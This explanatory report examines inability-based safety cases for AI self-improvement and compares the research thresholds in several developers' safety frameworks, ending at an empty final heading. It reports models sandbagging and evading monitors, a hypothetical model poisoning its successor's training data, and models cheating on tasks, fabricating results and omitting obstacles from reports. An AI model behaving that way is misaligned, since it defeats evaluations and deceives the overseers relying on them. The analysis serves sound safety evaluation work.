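# Levels of AI research capability that a self-improvement inability claim must exclude

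## What an inability claim about AI research says

AI research and development means making new AI systems and improving existing ones. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading companies and run many of the experiments, so today's models help produce the models that will replace them. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines "recursive self-improvement" as the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that point has not been reached and is not inevitable.

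One way for a developer to argue that a model is safe is to claim that it is too weak at AI research to cause a catastrophe by improving itself, even if its goals are wrong. This is an inability claim, and how much assurance it gives depends on what the developer means by AI research.

### How developers make a frontier model

Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, begins with pretraining. Engineers gather a very large body of text, code and images and run a program that adjusts the model's billions of numerical settings until the model predicts well what comes next in that material. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring rule or a second model grades each attempt, and the training program shifts the settings towards whatever scored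 well. Developers also use this later training to instil conduct they want, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests.

Researchers rarely put an untried idea into such an expensive run. They first test a new data mixture or training method on small models, compare the results and scale up what worked. OpenAI described the later steps in September 2026: staff test improvements at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. The developer then evaluates the model for skill, dangerous abilities and signs of unintended aims.

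Public release comes last, often after the developer's own staff have begun to use the model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. It points out that rules that take effect only at public release do not address the risks of automated research.

AI systems take part in nearly every step of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Coding agents write the code for experiments, other systems generate artificial training data, and AI tools draw charts and look for patterns across runs. The paper cites an early experiment on ranking ideas, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do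 better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI helps with large training runs. Anthropic has since reported an anecdote in which an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes in about two hours, when the same work would normally take two to three days.

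Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. Bodkin and colleagues relay company figures showing that by August Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work and at least collaborated on over 90%. Leading, on this scale, means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

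### The argument, premise by premise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several British industries rely on the method, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted it to AI in *Safety Cases*. A developer would argue that its AI systems, running in a particular setting for a particular period, are acceptably unlikely to cause a catastrophe (they suggest a probability of 0.1% as an example), and a regulator or other evaluator would judge the argument. The setting can be the developer's own laboratory, and Clymer and colleagues count using powerful AI to automate machine learning research as a form of internal deployment.

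An inability claim is the claim that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. One way to sort this and other safety arguments is to compare them to the reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. He may be in jail, which corresponds to control measures around an AI system. He may be honest, or the head of the security service may vouch that the diamond is secure. Inability corresponds to the robber being an infant who cannot yet walk, in which case neither the locks nor his character matter.

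Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this the "simplest and best understood argument" of its kind. A formula from Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, shows why it is simple. Scheming, in their usage, is the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and they write the probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome as a product of three factors:

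P(outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, given that it can) × P(outcome, given that AI will scheme)

To lower the middle factor, a developer has to show something about the model's goals, and Balesni and colleagues consider the science of doing so too immature to support a safety case. An argument that the model is incapable of harm addresses the last factor instead, and the developer can make it without a theory of the model's goals. If the last factor is close to zero, the product is too, even if the model is certain to scheme.

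Applied to self-improvement, the argument runs as follows.

1. The catastrophe requires a certain research capability, C.
2. Tests show that the model lacks C.
3. The tests would have revealed C if the model had it.
4. Therefore the model cannot cause the catastrophe.

The evidence for premise 2 is usually indirect, because nobody can safely test whether a model would set off runaway self-improvement. Testers instead use proxy tasks, smaller tasks that a model with C should be able to do. For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues set out the steps from a description of how the harm would happen, to proxy tasks, to test results, and each step needs its own justification. Such evidence can also become outdated, as happened with the benchmark CORE-Bench. It gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results, which Anthropic calls a prerequisite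 for original research. In 2024 systems succeeded about 20% of the time, and a developer could have cited the failures to support an inability claim. Fifteen months later the best systems had nearly reached the maximum score. That doesn't prove that they can do original research, but developers can no longer cite failure on this benchmark as evidence that they can't.

Premise 3 brings the model's goals back into the argument, because a model that "sandbags", or deliberately underperforms, can fail a test of something it is able to do. The claim is independent of the model's goals only if the testers can rule this out. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks and then testing it again, since failure after such training is stronger evidence of real inability. This is difficult for research because a task that takes weeks yields few demonstrations.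 Balesni and colleagues add that the demonstrators must be at least as capable as the model would be if it were trying. They also note that the premise can fail without sandbagging, since the testers may have overlooked a relevant ability or the tasks may not resemble real work closely enough, which is a particular problem with long tasks.

A sound test result can become outdated because better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and use tools, can raise the model's performance after testing. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even at easier versions of the dangerous task.

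Whether both premises hold depends on the choice of C in premise 1. For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues start from the "easiest" routes to harm, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, reasoning that a model that cannot manage these is unlikely to manage anything worse. By the same reasoning, C should be the lowest level of research ability that would let the catastrophe happen. If a developer sets C lower than that, at writing code that works, premise 1 is very secure, because no one improves an AI system without code, but premise 2 is false of every current frontier model. If C is instead the ability to run an entire laboratory without people, premise 2 becomes much easier to support, but premise 1 becomes doubtful, since a catastrophe may require less. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, made this objection to Anthropic's argument in its *Updated Review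 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), saying that the argument misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rest on inability arguments, and that other arguments will replace these as systems cross dangerous thresholds. A developer whose models keep improving therefore has a reason to prefer a high C, since it keeps inability, the simplest argument, available for longer.

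### Acceleration and influence

"Catastrophe" in premise 1 covers two dangers, and they may call for different values of C.

Acceleration risk is the danger that AI capabilities grow faster than people can assess and secure them. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports a scenario from Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research. He estimates that perhaps a few dozen top researchers are behind the biggest innovations, and imagines a company that can run thousands or millions of AI copies at their level. If the time between a laboratory's model generations shrinks from a year to a month, its safety staff have a month to find out what the new model can do and build safeguards against it. This danger exists even if every copy has the goals its developers intended.

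Influence risk is the danger that a misaligned model shapes its successors' aims, training or tests without anyone noticing. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model working inside a developer's laboratory that poisons the next model's training data, for example by adding information about the developer's safety protocols. This can happen even if AI progress does not speed up. Bodkin and colleagues observe that flaws passed from research work into a trained model may never be detected, and are costly to fix because the developer has to retrain the model. Anthropic suggests that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors.

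To accelerate a laboratory, a model has to produce a great deal of good research over months. To influence a successor, it may need only a few well-placed changes and access to the data or code, which a model already has if it is instructed to prepare training data. A model can therefore have one of these two values of C without the other. It might be too weak to speed up research by much but still able to corrupt a dataset, or it might do useful research quickly but be very bad at hiding anything. A developer cannot support an inability claim about influence by arguing that reviewers would catch the change, because Balesni and colleagues define inability as what a model cannot do even when nobody tries to prevent it. An appeal to reviewers is a control argument, and it needs evidence about the reviewers.

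### Five candidates for C

The capability that a claim rules out could sit at any of five levels.

- Research engineering assistance: an AI system writes code and runs experiments that a person has specified and will judge.
- Junior-researcher work: an AI system carries a defined research task of days or weeks to a usable result with little help.
- Research direction: an AI system decides which questions to study, which results to believe and where to spend computing power.
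- Full automation: AI systems do every part of AI research and need no human contribution.
- Rate multiplier: a laboratory's models improve some number of times faster than they did in a stated earlier period.

Companies' labels fit these levels only roughly. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* describes it, in the company's words, as a system for well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that does such tasks is at the lower edge of the junior-researcher level.

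The first four levels describe which work AI does, while the rate multiplier measures an outcome, so it is a mistake to treat the multiplier as the highest level on the same scale. Developers' thresholds use both kinds of measure, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common threshold based on the rate of progress alone. But the same kind of AI work can produce very different rates of progress. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and it expects computing power to be a further limit. A laboratory with abundant chips might therefore speed up considerably by using AI assistants while people still choose every research question, and a laboratory short of chips might automate everything and speed up only a little.

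The multiplier also differs from labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers' own work goes with AI than without it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and neither figure measures how much faster the company's models were improving.

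The difference also changes what counts as evidence for premise 2. Testers can give a model proxy tasks in engineering, junior research or choosing between research ideas before anyone uses it for real work. A rate multiplier describes a whole laboratory, including its staff and chips, so no test of the model alone can measure it. A developer must either forecast it or estimate it from a record of progress, and a record long enough to be convincing would cover months in which the acceleration was already under way.

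## How safety frameworks word their AI research thresholds

Several AI companies have published their chosen values of C in safety frameworks, which are policies that set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards that should follow when a model reaches one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published such frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. The wording has some legal weight because a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

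Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon each have a threshold for AI research. Their values of C differ widely, and Anthropic has changed its value several times.

### Anthropic's wording from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic added an AI research threshold to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024, out of concern that AI could advance faster than the company could evaluate it. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The higher level was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in computing power, including gains from better algorithms, so a training method that gets the same result from half the chips counts as doubling the chips.

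AI R&D-4 is the junior-researcher level, which Anthropic linked more to influence risk than to speed. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. In its notes on the May 2025 revision, Anthropic described the danger at this level as sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally does not require anyone to steal the model.

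On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later it replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. The current policy has no threshold at the level of an entry-level researcher, though Anthropic says adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

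Version 3.0 still defined the threshold by acceleration. AI would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, effective 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, so the threshold is a rate multiplier rather than a measure of labour uplift.

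The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July. The threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains", covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, and its models can cross the threshold in either of two ways:

- The models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
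- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate, and it is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering. Growth in headcount or computing power does not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example in which a laboratory normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so effective scale grows 9² = 81 times rather than 18. More generally, if effective scale normally grows by a factor of *g* in a year, then at *m* times the normal rate it grows by a factor of *g* to the power *m*.

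The July revision also set two baselines for the new rate. Progress must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. If chips became scarce, a laboratory working without AI might progress at only half its former best rate. AI tools that doubled this reduced rate would return the laboratory to its old speed, which would not cross the threshold. Anthropic excludes this case because the slowdown might keep cancelling out AI's contribution, leaving progress steady. The wording therefore fits Anthropic's stated purpose of capturing the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but it is a poor test of what a model can do. The laboratory in this example would already depend on AI for half its progress, and it would accelerate as soon as chips became plentiful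 again.

Anthropic's threshold includes expected progress, so a forecast is enough to meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Influence risk now has its own threshold in version 3.4, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Such systems meet the threshold if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic allows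 that the safety argument for this threshold may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but that argument requires evidence that a model cannot commit sabotage, which is not established by showing that it cannot run a laboratory.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of the policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.4 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the Automated R&D threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and assess Claude's alignment systematically. It recommends that every frontier developer go further and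 make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. It also recommends that developers consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence, since AI systems may by then have produced much of the research behind such an argument.

Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry standard on its own. It promises to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make the safety argument themselves.

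### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon

OpenAI has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement, High and Critical. They date from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Although a mid-career engineer is senior to an entry-level researcher, this level of research engineering assistance is a lower bar than Anthropic's old threshold, which required the model to do the entry-level researcher's whole job. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released at this level, according to passages from its system card in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and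 Sol*.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is sufficient. The leading indicator, meant to give early warning, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is an improvement of a full model generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. In Anthropic's example, where effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, a full year at this pace would increase it about 59,000-fold (9⁵), while Anthropic's own threshold requires an 81-fold increase.

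OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. Stelling and colleagues say OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at that level.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, also sets two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The company links such levels to a scale from the research institute RAND that grades how well a developer protects its models against theft. Stelling and colleagues quote the company's reasoning that a thief with unrestricted access to such a model could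 build still more powerful ones.

The single AI research threshold in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) is AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models. Amazon commits not to deploy a model above the threshold without appropriate safeguards.

| Threshold | Work replaced | Who directs it | Rate implied | Safeguard triggered |
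|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (March 2025 to February 2026) | All the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Presumably senior staff | None | A written case that the company has mitigated misalignment risks |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Company plans, with separate recommendations for the industry |
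| Anthropic, version 3.4, by substitution (July 2026) | All the work of its research scientists and engineers | AI, so far as researchers choose the projects | None | Security projects, logging, alignment assessments and external review; delay only in stated situations |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, by acceleration (July 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | 2 times the baseline | The same |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | A mid-career research engineer's assistance to every researcher | The researchers | None | No deployment until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks |
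| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | All AI research | AI | 5 times the 2024 pace, as one of two indicators | Safeguards during development, and a halt without them |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | "Substantially" above historical rates | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | All the work of any Google team improving AI | AI, within the team's remit | None | Stronger security |
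| Amazon (February 2025) | All frontier research, development and deployment | AI | None | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |

### The same laboratory under each threshold

Companies define these thresholds by job, autonomy or rate. Job thresholds compare the model with an employee, such as an entry-level researcher or a mid-career engineer. Autonomy thresholds depend on whether the work could continue without people. Rate thresholds depend on how fast the laboratory produces results, and who did the work matters only for deciding what caused that rate.

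In a hypothetical laboratory, AI systems do 85% of the research work, measured by the hours people would have needed to do it. They write the code, run the experiments and draft the analyses. People choose every project, decide which results to believe and do the rest.

This laboratory has very probably passed OpenAI's High threshold. For every hour that a person works, the AI does work that would have taken people more than five and a half hours (85 divided by 15), so each researcher has the equivalent of several assistants. AI R&D-4 is harder to apply because it depends on what work makes up the remaining 15%. If that work consists of senior people's decisions, the AI does an entry-level researcher's entire job and has crossed the threshold. If every junior project gets stuck at some point and needs a person's help, the AI has not fully automated the job, even though it does the same share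 of the work.

Anthropic and Amazon define their autonomy thresholds by what the models could do. The laboratory seems to be well below both thresholds because people choose the projects, so AI has not replaced the whole research staff, as in Anthropic's definition, or all human researchers, as in Amazon's. But a laboratory may keep people in charge of choosing projects out of caution or habit when its models could choose about as well. In that case, its division of labour is no evidence that the models lack the ability. A developer that wants to claim inability therefore has to test its models on choosing projects.

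How fast the laboratory's models improve depends on the supply of chips as well as the 85% figure. If they improve 1.3 times as fast as before, the laboratory is below Anthropic's threshold of 2 and OpenAI's Critical indicator of 5, and Google DeepMind's word "substantially" might or might not apply. At 2.5 times, the laboratory would cross Anthropic's threshold, provided the gain plausibly came from automation and seemed likely to grow, but would reach only half of OpenAI's indicator.

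So a laboratory with a given division of labour could be above OpenAI's High threshold, below Amazon's, and above or below Anthropic's depending on its supply of chips. Its developer's claim that the models were "below the threshold for automated AI research" could be true under one framework and false under another.

### Missing measurements and proposed alternatives

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on the criterion of giving risk thresholds as numbers. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift that meant. OpenAI did better because of its one-fifth figure. No company stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity, so outsiders cannot tell why a threshold should be double the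 old rate instead of one and a half times or five times. The scores cover what companies had written by 2025, so they do not reflect Anthropic's rewritten policy.

Anthropic's current threshold includes a number but does not fully answer the criticism, because Anthropic does not say which measure of "aggregate capabilities" has to double its pace. It mentions effective scale only in an example, and two evaluators who chose different measures could reach different verdicts. Anthropic argues that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be far too strict. For that reason, in 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative argument that a model is well below the threshold. The worry is reasonable because benchmarks become outdated quickly, but this approach leaves Anthropic both making the argument and judging whether it succeeds.

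The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI has a conflict of interest in judging whether its own models have crossed the threshold. It points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator, while British and American government institutes had helped test the model's cyber abilities. It also objects that OpenAI never defines a "superhuman research-scientist". AI systems already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI would have to say what more the phrase requires. The post proposes that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold. That would remove the conflict of interest, but they would still need a definition to apply.

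*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold differently. It recommends minimum safeguards for when AI agents either significantly automate AI development or significantly accelerate it. One safeguard is that developers should still thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems after automating the process. Because either condition is enough, the imagined laboratory would need the safeguards even at 1.3 times the old rate, since AI does most of its work. But "significantly" is as vague as the wording that Stelling and colleagues criticise.

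Tom Davidson of Forethought Research proposes a threshold of three times the 2020–23 pace of software progress, meaning improvement from better algorithms and training methods rather than extra chips. This threshold can coincide with Anthropic's doubling of total progress, which also counts growth in computing power. In Anthropic's example, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year. At triple the pace, they would become 3³ = 27 times as efficient. With the usual threefold growth in computing power, effective scale would grow 27 × 3 = 81 times, which is what Anthropic's doubling requires. If chips normally contributed more than algorithms, tripling software progress would fall short of doubling the total.

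An advantage of Davidson's version is that buying more chips does not bring a developer closer to the threshold, and a chip shortage does not hide faster software progress unless it also slows the research. Its baseline is also fixed, while Anthropic must estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. However, Davidson's version requires a developer to work out how much of its progress came from better algorithms and how much from more computing power.

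## Assisting with research engineering

At the lowest of the five levels, a person decides what to build or which experiment to run, and judges the result. The system writes and debugs the code, runs the experiment and makes it faster.

An assisting system can run a program, read the error messages and work out what went wrong, so it can keep working on the program after repeated failures. Ordinary code completion falls short of this level because it only suggests the next few lines as an engineer types, leaving the engineer to run and debug the program.

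Junior-researcher work begins when the instruction is a question instead of a specification. Following an instruction to train three models on different data mixtures and plot their accuracy on long documents takes only engineering skill. To find out why accuracy falls on long documents, a system must also choose experiments that could give the answer and notice when a result is too weak to rely on. Junior-researcher projects usually last longer too, but a system could spend a week speeding up one program and still be doing engineering.

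OpenAI's figures for 2026 fit this division of labour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company sorted its coding agents' activity into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Between January and August, agents did more across the stages of research, including some troubleshooting that internal support teams used to handle. High-level planning remained rare, and people still set priorities and assessed results. The research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents' total effort was still below the people's. The ratio measures effort rather than results, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day it spends finding a serious bug. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but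 by then researchers had more computing power as well as better agents.

### What a share of code measures

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In April 2026, Google put the AI-written share of its own new code at 75%. Anthropic's figure is good evidence that Claude regularly writes code that meets a frontier developer's standards, although it doesn't measure how carefully people review that much code.

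The two percentages are hard to compare because companies count differently. In June 2024 Google's engineers reported that AI completion supplied half of the characters in their code, counting accepted suggestions against hand-typed characters and excluding pasted text. That October the company reported a lower share, more than a quarter of new code, because it used a different measure.

Even a well-defined share of AI-written code is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up engineering. Suppose a laboratory's engineers used to write 1,000 lines a day. AI's share is 80% if it now writes 800 of those lines and people write 200. It is also 80% if people still write 1,000 and AI adds 4,000. In the first case, the laboratory produces as much code as before with less typing. In the second, it produces five times as much, but some of that may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.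 The share also doesn't show whose idea the code implements or how important each line is, and one line that changes how a training run scores its model can matter more than a thousand lines of tests.

Writing code is also only 25–35% of software development, according to Dubach (2026). At the upper end, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would leave 65% of the work untouched, so development would go at most 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as fast. An agent that also debugs and runs experiments can exceed that limit because it takes over some of the remaining work. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much of that work it takes over.

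### RE-Bench and the training-code task

Tests with a fixed task and a human comparison show more clearly what a model can do. The best known of the early ones is RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in November 2024. It has seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. One is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does. Another is to write a faster kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on an AI chip. Others involve repairing a damaged model or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run.

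A score of 0 on RE-Bench means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution that an expert wrote with more time. METR had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting code in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

Whether the AI agents outperformed the human experts depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, and METR let them split their time among many short attempts and keep the best. But they gained much less from extra time than the experts did, because they were worse at learning from a failed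 approach and building on a partial success. In 2024 a developer could therefore have used RE-Bench to argue that its model was weak at long engineering projects, but not that it was no help with short ones.

By February 2026 the argument about longer projects was also much weaker. Google DeepMind reported an average RE-Bench score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. That average exceeded a standard that most experts had not reached in a working day. The new model cut the running time of the fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the reference solution. Google DeepMind still judged the model to be below its thresholds for AI research, which require far more than good scores on seven self-contained problems.

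In a similar task, Anthropic gives Claude working code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and asks it to make the code as fast as it can. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

These speed-ups would not carry over to a frontier training run, because the task's starting code leaves a great deal of room for improvement, while experts have already spent years tuning frontier training code. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it used 38–43% of its chips' theoretical peak speed. Even perfect engineering would have made the same calculation on the same chips at most about 2.6 times as fast (1/0.38). The task is better evidence of Claude's skill than of how much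 time that skill saves Anthropic.

### Trials with working developers

METR has tried to measure directly how much time AI tools save. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. When the developers could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

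The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. They knew their projects very well, so the tools had less to add, and the codebases were large and full of unwritten conventions. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading and rejecting code.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI tools can do, because the models are several generations old and the developers were maintaining mature software rather than running AI experiments. The error in the developers' own estimates is still relevant, because Anthropic's survey of its research staff relies on the same kind of estimate.

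METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but in its February 2026 update it called the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect (METR, 2026). The raw estimates were an 18% time saving for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, and both margins of error included no saving. Some people reported this as an "18% productivity boost", but Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR did not find this.

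The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% for eight of them and by 80% for the other two. The true saving is 24%, but if the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures 10%. Developers also now run several agents at once, which makes their time harder to measure. If four tasks finish together after two hours, timing each task separately wrongly counts two hours of the developer's time for each one. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers work with four or more agents at the same time.

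METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models "cause material acceleration" and that the true effect was probably larger than it appears in the raw data. This is evidence of a speedup, but not of any particular size. An inability claim doesn't depend on the exact size, because a model that makes experienced engineers materially faster is plainly able to assist them.

### OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

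OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement but places GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model launched with it, below the High threshold. Four months earlier, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had placed all three GPT-5.6 models below that threshold.

OpenAI used five tests, which thezvi quotes from the card. In each, OpenAI sets the goal and the scoring method, and the model does the engineering.

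| Test | What the model has to do | What OpenAI fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed | The failed experiment's code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip | The output, which must stay the same |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch | The accuracy the trained model must reach |
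| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model through further training | The task it must improve at, and the budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train and refine a model on data from a competition | The held-out examples that test its predictions |

The largest improvement thezvi picks out is on NanoGPT, where he calls the score a "huge jump". He thinks the five tests are too few to give a full picture, but good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience using the model internally. He also wants OpenAI to explain why some scores went down.

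The border between Astra and Sol is less sharp than their different ratings suggest. According to thezvi, the two models score nearly the same on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Other tests show substantial differences. A developer could therefore place two models of nearly equal general ability on opposite sides of the threshold, so the choice of tests is very important.

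OpenAI announced its automated research intern in early September, more than two months before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first "externally released" model rated High. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. For a danger that arises inside the laboratory, the date a model first reached High in internal use would be more informative than its release date.

A low score is weaker evidence than an honestly earned high one, because a model that scores low may be hiding an ability, while one that writes a fast kernel must be able to write it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without being caught. Sol's rating below High therefore depends partly on OpenAI's ability to rule out sandbagging.

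High scores can overstate a model's capability, because the model may cheat. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in that model than in any other public model it had evaluated. The GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Users have to spend time checking the work of an assistant like this, and it may be less useful than its test scores imply. But a developer can't base an inability claim on that unreliability, since a model that misreports its experiments may still be capable of running them properly.

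### When a faster training loop counts as research

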